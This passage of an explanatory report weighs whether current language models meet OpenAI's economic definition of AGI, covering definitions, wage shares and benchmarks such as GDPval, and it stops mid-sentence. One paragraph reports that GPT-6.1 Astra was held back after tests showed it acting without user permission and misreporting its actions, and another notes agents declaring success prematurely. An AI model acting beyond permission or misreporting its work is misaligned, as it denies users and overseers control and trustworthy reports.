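# Do current AI models already meet an economic definition of general intelligence once they are trained for particular occupations?

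## The claim and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, unlike software that only plays chess. Definitions vary, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses an economic one. Its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some people believe that today's large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that ChatGPT runs on, already meet this definition. Others believe they would if someone trained them for one occupation after another.

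In the May 2025 podcast *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who gave an unusually blunt version of the occupation-by-occupation idea. Douglas worked on scaling up reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward, and Bricken studied what goes on inside models. Bricken argued that even if progress stalled completely and the models turned out to be good at scattered things but to lack general intelligence, we should expect office work to be automated within five years, because it is so valuable and data on it is so easy to collect. He thought this would hold "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed, saying that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient" to automate office jobs if someone gathers enough suitable data, and he thought the expense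 trivial next to the salaries employers now pay for that work.

Both men meant this as a worst case. Neither thought progress had stalled, and a little earlier Douglas had forecast a "drop-in white collar worker", which he called very likely within two years and nearly certain within five. The worst case is interesting because it doesn't depend on any breakthrough, but it does depend on a large extrapolation. Douglas had said earlier in the interview that reinforcement learning had conclusively brought language models to expert level only in competitive programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. He and Bricken were also talking only about office work. They expected robots to lag, perhaps by a decade, and neither mentioned OpenAI's definition.

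### How a model is made

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine what the model produces when it receives some text. The weights are useless before training, which adjusts them in small steps towards values that give better output.

The first and longest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model reads an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. As Bricken explained to Patel, the model assigns probabilities across a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, and the training procedure rewards it according to the probability it gave to the token that came next. Even a poor guess yields some information, so the model learns a little from every token it reads. The resulting model knows a great deal and can continue any document, but nobody has yet trained it to be useful.

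Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes the standard recipe at the start of 2025 as two fairly short steps. Developers first trained the model to imitate demonstrations of good answers, then adjusted it towards the answers that human raters preferred. During 2025 the laboratories added a much longer step, reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding puzzles. It worked so well that they gave it computing power they had originally meant for pre-training. Karpathy credits this step with most of that year's gains, and says models stayed about the same size while the reinforcement learning runs got longer. This is at least one large success for the idea that a model can be made much better at a job after pre-training.

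Post-training depends on pre-training, though, because a model learns from reward only if it sometimes succeeds, and pre-training gets it to that point. Bricken's example was that models before roughly GPT-3 or GPT-4 couldn't write coherently enough for human raters to start giving feedback on what they liked. The starting weights therefore limit what later training can do, or at least how efficiently it can do it.

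The finished weights still only turn text into text. To get work done, developers put them inside a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, files, some form of memory and a loop in which to act. Willison (2026) describes a coding agent as a harness that extends a language model with hidden instructions and tools the model can call. For example, a user might ask for one phrase to be replaced with another throughout a file. The model, running in a data centre, issues the commands, and the harness carries them out on the user's own machine and returns the results.

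A harness can change a model's results a good deal without changing its weights. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must work out unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that the same model scored 62.7% in the test's neutral standard harness. Anyone who claims that a model can or can't do a job needs to name the harness too.

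Vertical post-training is post-training aimed at the work of one occupation, industry or employer ("vertical" is business jargon for a single line of trade). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that OpenAI already advertises Astra's ability to draft a tax return from an American wage statement. A company that wanted the model to do a tax preparer's whole job might collect several thousand returns with the preparers' working papers and train the model to imitate them. It might then build a simulated tax office, with the usual software and some difficult clients, and write a grader, which is a program or scoring guide for judging whether each return is right. The model would practise there, and training would adjust its weights to favour whatever scored well. If the training worked, the company would have a new set of weights that made the model better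 at taxes.

Karpathy describes this division of labour by comparing models to college graduates. He suspects that the big laboratories will "graduate the generally capable college student", and that other companies will turn teams of these graduates into "deployed professionals in specific verticals". The comparison is helpful, but it covers more than vertical post-training, because Karpathy lists fine-tuning (further training of the weights) alongside private data, feedback loops, and what he calls sensors and actuators. Much of that list can go into a harness. A firm could conceivably get its professional without changing the weights, or could train a model for months and then find that the main obstacle was the model's lack of access to the firm's files.

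Karpathy was guessing at who would capture the market, not claiming that the graduates are good enough to become professionals in most occupations. In the same post he described models as "jagged", brilliant near tasks that can be checked during reinforcement learning and easily confused elsewhere, and he asked what it would look like to beat all the benchmarks and still not have AGI. The comparison also assumes that a model keeps learning on the job every day as a human graduate does, which it may not.

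### Three versions of the claim

"Current AI already meets the definition, more or less" can mean at least three things, and people switch between these meanings without noticing. Here, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date.

- (a) A current frontier model meets the Charter definition as released, in a general-purpose harness.
- (b) The existing weights of such a model would meet the definition after vertical post-training for one occupation after another.
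- (c) Existing training methods would meet the definition given enough data, even if that means pre-training a new model.

Each claim in the list is weaker than the one before it. If a model meets the definition as released, it needs no vertical post-training, so (b) follows trivially from (a). If vertical post-training of existing weights is enough, then existing methods are enough, because vertical post-training is one of them, so (c) follows from (b). The reverse implications don't hold. Showing that no released model comes close to the definition refutes (a) but not (b) or (c), and a good case for (c) is not yet a reason to believe (b).

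Douglas asserted (c). He used the word "algorithms", and his next remarks make its meaning fairly clear. Patel asked whether he meant something like pre-training on records of everything people do in their jobs, or a reinforcement learning procedure built from screen recordings. Douglas wanted a mixture. If you could "pre-train on every screen in America", he said, you could design quite different reinforcement learning tasks from the ones that the existing internet allows. Such data would go into a model during pre-training, before it had the weights that anyone would later specialise. When they discussed model size, Bricken added that anyone who wants AGI has to pay for a bigger model.

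The argument the two men gave supports only the weaker claim. They argued that because the work is valuable, people will be willing to pay for data on it, and that training on this data will produce a capable model. That model need not be one that existed in May 2025. Bricken's line about spoon-feeding every task does sound like (b) when quoted alone, and perhaps he would accept (b) too.

Claims (b) and (c) differ in what would still have to be obtained. Under (b), the model weights already exist, and the missing ingredients are demonstrations, simulated offices and graders. Under (c), they can include a national archive of screen recordings and a new pre-training run on it. Claim (c) is weaker and also very hard to refute, because whenever a model fails at some occupation, a defender can answer that it hasn't seen enough of the right data yet. That answer is always available unless someone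 fixes in advance how much data and money count as "enough", so a version of (c) with a stated budget would be a much better claim.

The distinction also affects how to interpret progress since 2025. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, with pre-training on more than 100,000 specialised processors (GPUs). If Astra can do jobs that the models of May 2025 couldn't, that would count in Douglas's favour, though any methods OpenAI has invented since then would also deserve some of the credit. It would be almost no evidence of how far vertical post-training could have taken the 2025 weights. The word "current" in (a) and (b) needs a date, because otherwise every new release will seem to confirm claims about earlier models.

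### Who has claimed what since

Most of the public argument since then has been about (a). On 8 January 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball published *Among the Agents* on Hyperdimensional, an essay about what he had done in a month with coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness. He had automated his invoices, replicated three machine-learning papers and built a model to predict American corn yields, among a dozen other things. He wrote that these agents had become capable enough to meet "some definitions" of AGI, and he began calling them "infant AGI".

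Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, disagreed the same month in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. By her account, Ball claimed that Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. She argued that people do plenty of useful cognitive work that Opus 4.5 couldn't yet do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

Ball and Cotra were partly discussing different claims. Ball's essay doesn't name OpenAI's definition, and the phrase "some definitions" commits him to very little. His evidence couldn't have supported the stronger claim that AI meets OpenAI's definition. He chose the projects and judged the results himself, and he warned readers that the agents were overconfident and tended to declare success too early, which he handled by making them write out plans and ways of checking each feature. He describes a very productive assistant under supervision, while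 OpenAI's Charter definition requires "highly autonomous" systems. Cotra didn't think the label was worth arguing about much. She thought the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down" and preferred a milestone nobody could blur, an AI population that could maintain and copy itself if every human died.

A position between (a) and (b) is that the weights are already good enough and only the harness is missing. Cotra rejected it in a footnote. She thought agents still lagged behind people in basic abilities, notably learning on the job and flexible long-term memory, and that these gaps explained why agents did worse on long, open-ended projects even though they beat human experts on one-shot tasks.

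Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* disputed the same position a little later in 2026, when people on social media were calling Claude Code and GPT-5.3 AGI. On his reading of OpenAI's definition, you would have to prefer hiring an AI to hiring a human for almost any job, and he thought current AI clearly fell short of that. The next section considers whether "most" work means almost any job. Todd had two replies to the claim that only the harness is missing. First, some of the gaps seemed to him to be gaps in raw skill. Second, even if they weren't, building the harness is a large part of the challenge, so we don't have AGI until somebody builds it. The second reply counts against (a) but not (b), which is a claim about what the weights could become. The first would also count against (b), but only if vertical post-training can't fill the gaps, which we would have to find out by training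 a model and measuring it.

Cotra and Todd were also writing about models that newer ones have since replaced. Todd's list of weaknesses included simple web navigation, and Astra's main selling point is that it operates a computer the way a person does. Forlini reported that at the launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. Axios reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

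It's the most senior endorsement that (a) has received from OpenAI, but it's ambiguous. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the same briefing in which a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it) and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". None of these accounts shows him arguing that Astra meets the Charter's definition. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) suggests that he probably had a weaker idea in mind, a system that does well-specified tasks under human supervision rather than one that could be left to work unsupervised.

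Events at OpenAI that month fit this reading. On 28 September the company held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done, problems an employer would recognise. Other people in the company may also be less sure than Brockman that AGI has arrived. Three days after the launch, the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* that an OpenAI executive put progress towards AGI at 80%, with an internal system to follow by the end of 2026. This is a single press report and deserves caution.

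*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, uses its own definition of AGI, which requires only effectiveness in a specific domain "under close supervision". It's hard to see how a system that needs close supervision could also be highly autonomous, as the Charter requires, so Forrester's conclusion that AGI has arrived doesn't support a claim about the Charter's definition.

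Two weeks after the launch, Ethan Mollick (2026) made a milder and more useful claim in *The Overhang*. He wrote that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 can reliably do weeks' worth of human work "when properly guided and harnessed", and are already enough to transform large parts of the economy. He had Astra turn a text-only adventure game from 1977 into a playable 3D one. He had Fable 5.1 reconstruct Umberto Eco's private library from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues, which meant placing about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots. As far as Mollick reports, neither model had been specially trained for these jobs.

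But Mollick guided the work. He picked the projects, and he knew the material well enough to notice where the models went wrong and ask for a second version. "None of these projects happened on their own", he wrote. If Mollick is right, released models have enormous economic value when an expert directs them, but someone could fully accept that and still deny (a).

OpenAI has since published figures on its own research staff that bear on the autonomy question. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour assignments without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour assignments, up from 13%. These gains are fast, but the agents still failed to finish most assignments of either length alone, even in OpenAI's own line of work, with its own models and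 staff who know how to use them. The company maintains that humans are still central to the process.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same figures, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Vertical post-training for every occupation would require many such environments, so for now people would have to do much of that building, or at least repair what the agents build. OpenAI cautions that the rates partly reflect which tasks its staff chose to delegate.

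None of these people clearly asserts (b), the claim that existing weights need only vertical post-training. Ball and Brockman were talking about models as released, Douglas and Bricken about methods, and Mollick about models with an expert in charge. Karpathy came nearest with his graduates, but he never claimed that they could be turned into professionals across most of the economy. Since there isn't much testimony for or against (b), the case for it will have to rest on measurements of particular models before and after they are trained for particular jobs.

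## Choosing what counts as most economically valuable work

Testing claim (b), that existing weights need only vertical post-training, first requires deciding what the trained models must achieve. The Charter defines AGI in eleven words, which *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces back unchanged to at least March 2019. The Charter still doesn't specify a test, a threshold or who decides whether the definition has been met.

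The rest of the document offers a little more guidance. OpenAI wrote there that it expected AI to have broad effects on society before AGI, so large economic effects alone can't be enough to show that AGI has arrived. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The company evidently thought people could tell in advance that AGI was near.

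That may have been optimistic, because small differences in wording move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of AI experts whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects the time employers would take to adopt the machines, but it is still large for two phrases that sound fairly similar.

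### How autonomous, and better than whom

Autonomy comes in degrees. A model that drafts a contract for a lawyer to check clause by clause has a little, while a model that takes an assignment on Monday and delivers finished work on Friday has much more. The word "highly" in OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" presumably rules out the first model, but OpenAI did not specify how much autonomy is enough.

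The natural benchmark for autonomy is the person who does the job now. Human workers aren't fully autonomous, since junior accountants have managers who review their returns and chief executives answer to boards. If a system needs no more supervision than a competent employee in the same role, it's hard to see what further autonomy an employer could want. If it needs more, somebody is still doing part of the job. For example, if a model completes a ten-hour assignment but a person spends four extra hours checking it, it would be misleading to credit the model with ten hours of work, because it has saved only six.

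People often drop the requirement of high autonomy from OpenAI's definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes the definition without the word "highly", as does Information Age. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition but emphasise measurable task performance over the autonomous pursuit of goals. Mollick's guided projects would count towards AGI under a definition like theirs, but they count for much less under the one in OpenAI's Charter because he guided them.

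"Outperform humans" needs a comparison group. Todd points out that employers don't hire randomly selected people, so beating a random person at accountancy isn't very interesting. He describes a Google DeepMind scale that starts "competent" AGI at the median skilled human and "expert" AGI at the 90th percentile. Fletcher and Khan add other candidates, including the best human at each task and large groups of humans working together. The median skilled worker seems the best choice for a definition about work, because most employers have roughly average staff and almost no one could outperform the best person in the world at each task in their own job.

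The comparison should also let workers use their tools. A commenter under Todd's essay observed that a mathematician with good software is far more capable than one with pencil and paper. By 2026 those tools include AI models, which complicates the comparison. Even if Astra outperforms a bookkeeper working alone, a bookkeeper using Astra may do better work than Astra does by itself, which would give an employer reason to keep both.

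Definitions also differ on whether matching human work is enough. Sarma and colleagues require only work "at or above human level", and Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, require systems that "match or exceed" humans. OpenAI wrote "outperform". If expert judges rated a model's work exactly as good as a professional's every time, the model would satisfy the first two definitions but fail OpenAI's on quality, though it might still pass on price or speed. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) reserves the term "transformative AGI" for systems that aren't held back by speed, scale or expense. Self-driving vehicles that automated every driving job wouldn't qualify on their own.

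The Charter definition doesn't mention cost, but it would be odd to ignore it when the subject is economically valuable work. An employer wouldn't say that a model outperforms people if it costs $5,000 to do a task for which people charge $50. The model's cost should include human checking and a share of the cost of training it for the job.

### Most of what?

OpenAI wrote "most", which in ordinary English means more than half. Todd reads it less literally, to mean that you'd prefer to hire an AI for almost any job, which is a much higher bar. He may have the word "general" in mind, since a system that was excellent at 51% of work and very bad at the rest would hardly seem general.

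METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sets a higher standard but covers only non-physical work. It defines AGI as AI that takes over nearly all such work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last for months. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it performs a job and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it's an AI. Mann would say "transformative AI" had arrived once agents could pass the test for 50% of jobs, weighted by money.

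Whether a model can do most economically valuable work can depend on how the work is weighted. Counting occupations gives a rare trade the same weight as retail sales. If a model could do nine of the ten tasks in every job, it would score 90% by tasks but 0% by whole jobs, because every job would still need a person. Counting hours treats an hour of surgery and an hour of filing as equal. Wages are probably the best available measure of "economically valuable", because they show what employers pay for the work.

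Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to this whole approach. She argued in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that the definition favours productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. It also excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. These are good reasons to dislike the definition, but a test of whether AI meets it should still measure economic value, because that is the criterion OpenAI chose.

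The wage weights also need a date. Suppose AI takes over bookkeeping and the price of bookkeeping falls almost to zero. Bookkeeping then disappears from the wage total, which leaves only the work that people still do better. If the weights kept changing this way, AI could take over one occupation after another and never reach half of the total, even though it would make steady progress measured against the wages of a fixed year. The fixed year seems clearly better, though someone would have to choose it before seeing the results.

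### A calculation by wages

Whether physical work counts makes a large difference to language models, and an estimate from early in the pandemic shows roughly how large. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used government surveys covering nearly 1,000 occupations. They ruled out an occupation if it met any of 15 conditions, such as most workers being outdoors every day or operating vehicles being very important. They then matched the remaining occupations to 2018 employment and pay data, and estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home and that those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages.

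A system that outperformed people at every one of those jobs, but could do no others, would cover all of computing, nearly all of law and teaching, and most of management and finance. Those jobs still make up less than half of the economy, at 46% of wages and 37% of all jobs. So if physical work counts and the unit is a whole job, a system confined to computers can't meet the Charter definition, no matter how good it gets or how much vertical post-training it receives for office work.

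If only computer work counts, the same system passes easily, and so does a much weaker one. Remote-capable jobs earn 46% of all American wages, so a system would need to take over jobs that earn half of that, or about 23% of all wages. Negele and colleagues limit their definition to "cognitive work", and METR limits its definition to "non-physical work". OpenAI's Charter has no such restriction.

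The result also depends on where you measure. In San Jose, in Silicon Valley, jobs that can be done from home pay 66% of local wages, so the imaginary system would pass half there through remote work alone. In Mexico and Turkey, fewer than 25% of jobs can be done from home. The Charter definition refers to "humans" without naming a country, and Dingel and Neiman found that poorer countries generally have smaller shares of remote-capable jobs. A worldwide calculation would probably make the four-point gap much wider.

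The 46% is rough, and some of the errors make it too high. Dingel and Neiman describe their estimate as an upper bound because they ruled out only jobs that clearly couldn't be done from home. They counted 98% of teachers as able to work remotely, and reclassifying teachers would cut the share of jobs counted as remote by about six points. Working from home also differs from working only through a computer, as a model does. For example, a manager at home still has to calm an angry client and persuade colleagues who have known her for years.

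A more important omission makes the estimate too low. Nurses write up notes and building contractors prepare bids, but none of that computer work is in the 46% because neither job can be done entirely from home. The jobs outside the estimate earn the other 54% of wages. If the imaginary system could also do 8% of the paid work in those jobs, its total would rise to just over 50% (46 plus 8% of 54). Eight per cent of an eight-hour day is less than 40 minutes, and many nurses probably spend longer than that on records. The estimate falls short of half when it counts whole jobs, but counting tasks instead may well close the gap.

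Wages are also an imperfect guide to output. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman cautioned that remote-capable jobs and other jobs probably depend on each other in important ways. For example, an architect's drawings are worth little if nobody can build the house.

### One system or a thousand

Vertical post-training would produce separate models, each with its own weights, for work such as tax and insurance claims. Perhaps no single model could do most jobs, but the whole family could. OpenAI's definition uses the word "systems", which could cover the whole family, though it isn't clear that OpenAI intended this. The plural could also refer to each system separately, as in "calculators outperform humans at arithmetic". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a paper about how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, describes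 economic definitions like OpenAI's as covering "a system, or collection of systems".

If any collection of tools counts as one system, though, the definition becomes far too easy to meet. Tractors, looms, spreadsheets and search engines together outperform humans at a huge amount of work. Fletcher and Khan observe that Excel beats any person at complex financial equations and that nobody has described Google's search engine as AGI. A reasonable limit would be to treat a family of models as one system only if every member comes from the same pre-trained weights and if software, rather than a person, sends each assignment to the right member. Such a family would look like a single product to a customer.

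Real jobs don't always fit within one occupation. The owner of a small restaurant might do bookkeeping, hiring, purchasing and some employment law in one afternoon. If a family of specialist models handled such work badly whenever it passed from one model to another, the family would be less general than its list of occupations suggested. Any test of the family should therefore include some jobs that none of the models were trained for.

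A deeper objection is that the generality may lie in the training process, including its human staff, rather than in the models, if people must collect demonstrations, build a simulated workplace and write graders for every occupation. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, has a version of this worry. In Fletcher and Khan's summary, developers can "buy" performance at a task with enough bespoke data, and the result is little evidence of whether the system can generalise. Chollet would measure how efficiently a system acquires skills it wasn't prepared for.

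Unlike Chollet's definition, OpenAI's Charter definition concerns performance at work, and an employer with a good tax model has no reason to care whether it could also learn plumbing. The objection has more force against the Charter's requirement that systems be "highly autonomous", because a process that needs teams of people for every new occupation isn't autonomous, even if the finished models are. The process could become autonomous if AI agents built the training themselves, but OpenAI's agents still fail at most of their attempts to build training environments.

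### Could do the job, or does it

Todd's reply about the missing harness, that we don't have AGI until somebody builds it, also applies to post-training. The Charter definition is in the present tense, so a model that could outperform claims adjusters after six months of training doesn't count as outperforming them today.

A defender of (b) can answer that human workers need training too. A bright 22-year-old can't audit a bank or remove an appendix, but nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence, because she could learn almost any job. On this view, an untrained model shouldn't have to meet a harder standard. The model even has one advantage, since a company has to train each human separately but can copy a trained model as often as it likes. An employer with 10,000 bookkeepers could spend 10,000 times as much on training one model as it spends on training each bookkeeper, for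 the same total.

I think this answer rebuts the charge that needing training shows a lack of general intelligence. It doesn't show that current models already meet the definition, because the 22-year-old could become a surgeon but doesn't yet outperform surgeons. If (b) is true, someone could turn today's weights into AGI, in the Charter's sense, at some price. For anyone planning ahead, that might matter more than whether the label applies today.

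A claim that a model "could be trained to" do an occupation has to include an adaptation budget, which limits the money, data and human labour a developer may use to fit the model to that occupation. With unlimited resources, the claim would exclude very little. The budget also helps with the comparison to human trainees, who learn from textbooks and ask questions when they get stuck, whereas a model may need thousands of graded attempts in a simulation built for it. One fair rule would give the model whatever an employer normally gives a new hire, such as manuals, old files and a few weeks of feedback, and count everything else against the budget.

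### Other economic definitions

OpenAI itself once needed a more exact definition because, under its partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison traces the history of this clause. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

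A profit threshold is easier to check than the Charter definition, although "able to generate" leaves room for argument, and Fletcher and Khan ask how anyone would establish that AGI had generated a given profit. The bigger problem is that profit doesn't measure whether a system outperforms people at most work. OpenAI could earn $100 billion from an assistant that made workers more productive without outperforming any of them. A system that could do most jobs might earn much less if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. Fletcher and Khan also worry that such a threshold rewards postponement and ambiguity. Other parties can have the opposite incentive. Fletcher and Khan cite a claim in Elon Musk's litigation against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI.

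In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. On 27 April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, which fits what Brockman told reporters in September. Aguilera Briones, more cautiously, notes that the companies didn't publish their reasons or disclose whether the panel still has any function. Either way, OpenAI now has much less contractual reason to settle what AGI means.

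Aguilera Briones also reports that forecasters and risk researchers commonly set the threshold at AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers have adopted it. Unlike the Charter's definition, this one specifies a date and a share, and it is much harder to meet. If people can do only 37% of American jobs entirely from home, a system confined to computers can't come close to 90% of roles.

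### How the Charter definition scores

Most of the choices above also come up when Aguilera Briones scores the Charter definition as a public standard. Aguilera Briones rates definitions low, partial or high on each of five criteria, and gives the Charter definition "partial" on all five.

- **Can people test it?** They could in principle, but the measurement would be enormous, and the boundaries of the occupations are unclear.
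- **Does it require breadth?** It does, though whoever applies it selects the occupations.
- **Is it explicit about autonomy?** OpenAI named autonomy without giving a condition that anyone could verify.
- **Does it specify the comparison?** The comparison is with human workers, at no particular percentile, quality or cost.
- **Does it keep its meaning over time?** Nothing fixes how to reinterpret the list of occupations as the economy changes.

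This is a middling result. The looser idea that AGI means beating humans at most cognitive tasks scores low on four of the five criteria. Chollet's definition scores high on three, as does one based on matching a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities.

The Charter does worse in a separate audit of who controls the definition. OpenAI wrote the definition and can revise it internally, nobody is responsible for certifying that a system meets it, and there is no outside appeal. OpenAI also has financial reasons both to announce AGI, which helps it raise money, and to deny it, which helps it avoid regulation.

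Aguilera Briones alone designed the framework, chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree. At least one rationale looks weak. The main text describes the Charter's position on autonomy as unstated, although the Charter's definition begins with "highly autonomous". The appendix gives a better reason, which is that the Charter attaches no verifiable condition to those words, and the score of "partial" still seems about right.

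Aguilera Briones concludes that economic definitions can't confirm or reject a claim that AGI has arrived without evidence that AI can broadly substitute for labour. Johnson, more drastically, doesn't believe Astra is AGI, on the ground that no definition is stable enough to judge it against. That goes too far, because vague definitions still have clear cases. A system that outperformed people at 95% of all paid work would satisfy nearly every reading of the Charter, and one that did so at only 5% would fail nearly all of them. Between those extremes, the verdict depends on choices that people rarely state.

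The table sets out six readings. Unless a row states its own standard, the system must outperform a typical skilled worker at no greater cost, and need no more supervision than an employee in the same job. The shares are for the US and are derived from Dingel and Neiman's estimate with 2018 employment and pay. They use jobs that can be done remotely as a rough proxy for computer work. Each reading can apply to a released model, as in claim (a), or to a family of models trained from the same weights, as in claim (b). The first row is closest to OpenAI's wording, and the third is a fairer test of language models.

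| Reading | What the system must do | Prospects for a system confined to computers |
|---|---|---|
| All work, by whole jobs | Outperform people in jobs that earn more than half of all wages | Can't pass, because it reaches 46% at most |
| All work, by tasks | Outperform people at tasks worth more than half of all wages, including computer tasks inside physical jobs | Could pass with every remote-capable job plus about 8% of the work in other jobs |
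| Computer work, by whole jobs | Outperform people in remote-capable jobs that earn more than half of that group's wages | Needs jobs that earn about 23% of all wages |
| Nearly all computer work (METR) | Automate the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects | Needs work that earns about 41% of all wages, if "vast majority" means 90% |
| Almost any job (Todd) | Be the employer's preferred hire for almost any job | Can't pass if physical jobs count |
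| 2025 roles (Aguilera Briones) | Be able to automate more than 90% of the roles of 2025 | Can't pass, because it reaches about 37% of jobs at most |

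## Measuring current models before they are trained for a job

Every reading of the Charter definition depends on how often a released model does a piece of paid work at least as well as the person now paid to do it. To measure this, evaluators usually collect work that a professional has produced, along with the instructions and files the professional used. They give a model the same instructions and files, and someone qualified compares the two results. The model is not trained for the occupation first, so the score bears directly on claim (a), that current models meet the definition as released. It is also the baseline for claim (b), that they would meet it after vertical post-training.

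Researchers built two large tests of this kind in 2025. At launch, the best model matched or beat professionals on nearly half the tasks in one test, but on only one in forty projects in the other.

### GDPval

OpenAI's test *GDPval*, named after gross domestic product, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues picked the occupations with the largest total wages from those in which at least 60% of tasks were digital. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year and include film editors, compliance officers and social workers.

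Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the spreadsheet, slide deck or other product the professional delivered. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled work from the model and the professional, which took over an hour per comparison. Each model made three attempts at every task, and three graders judged each attempt. The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

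A win-or-tie rate of 50% falls slightly short of equality with professionals, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals competed and tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% of the comparisons and so have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. However, the professionals in the comparison were probably better than the median skilled worker, because OpenAI required them to have at least four years' experience and a record of recognition and promotion.

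Models soon did much better than 50%. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes the test, reports 74.9% for GPT-5.2. A model that only matched the professionals would reach that rate only if half of all comparisons were ties.

Since then it has become harder to tell how models compare with people on these tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published when the model launched in July 2026, reports results from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It uses the same tasks but rates models against one another on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points usually means odds of ten to one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, scored 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760, against 1,494 for the older GPT-5.5. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a later score of 1,861 for Claude Opus 5. Its lead of 367 points over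 GPT-5.5 means that graders would prefer Opus 5's work about eight times in nine. These ratings show fast progress between models, but they don't show how often graders would prefer an accountant's work to a model's.

OpenAI launched Astra in September without a GDPval score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called the omission odd, since Brockman was announcing the AGI era and GDPval is the company's own test of economically valuable work. The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include neither GDPval nor GDPval-AA, but they do include other tests of professional work, such as AutomationBench, which involves completing tasks across business software. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

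This may not mean much, because OpenAI had already left out the comparison with professionals in July and has little reason to advertise a test on which an older model beat the experts. Still, Brockman's claim came without a current figure for how the model compares with people at paid work.

### The Remote Labor Index

The other test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. The researchers bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, along with the briefs and input files. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were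 very large.

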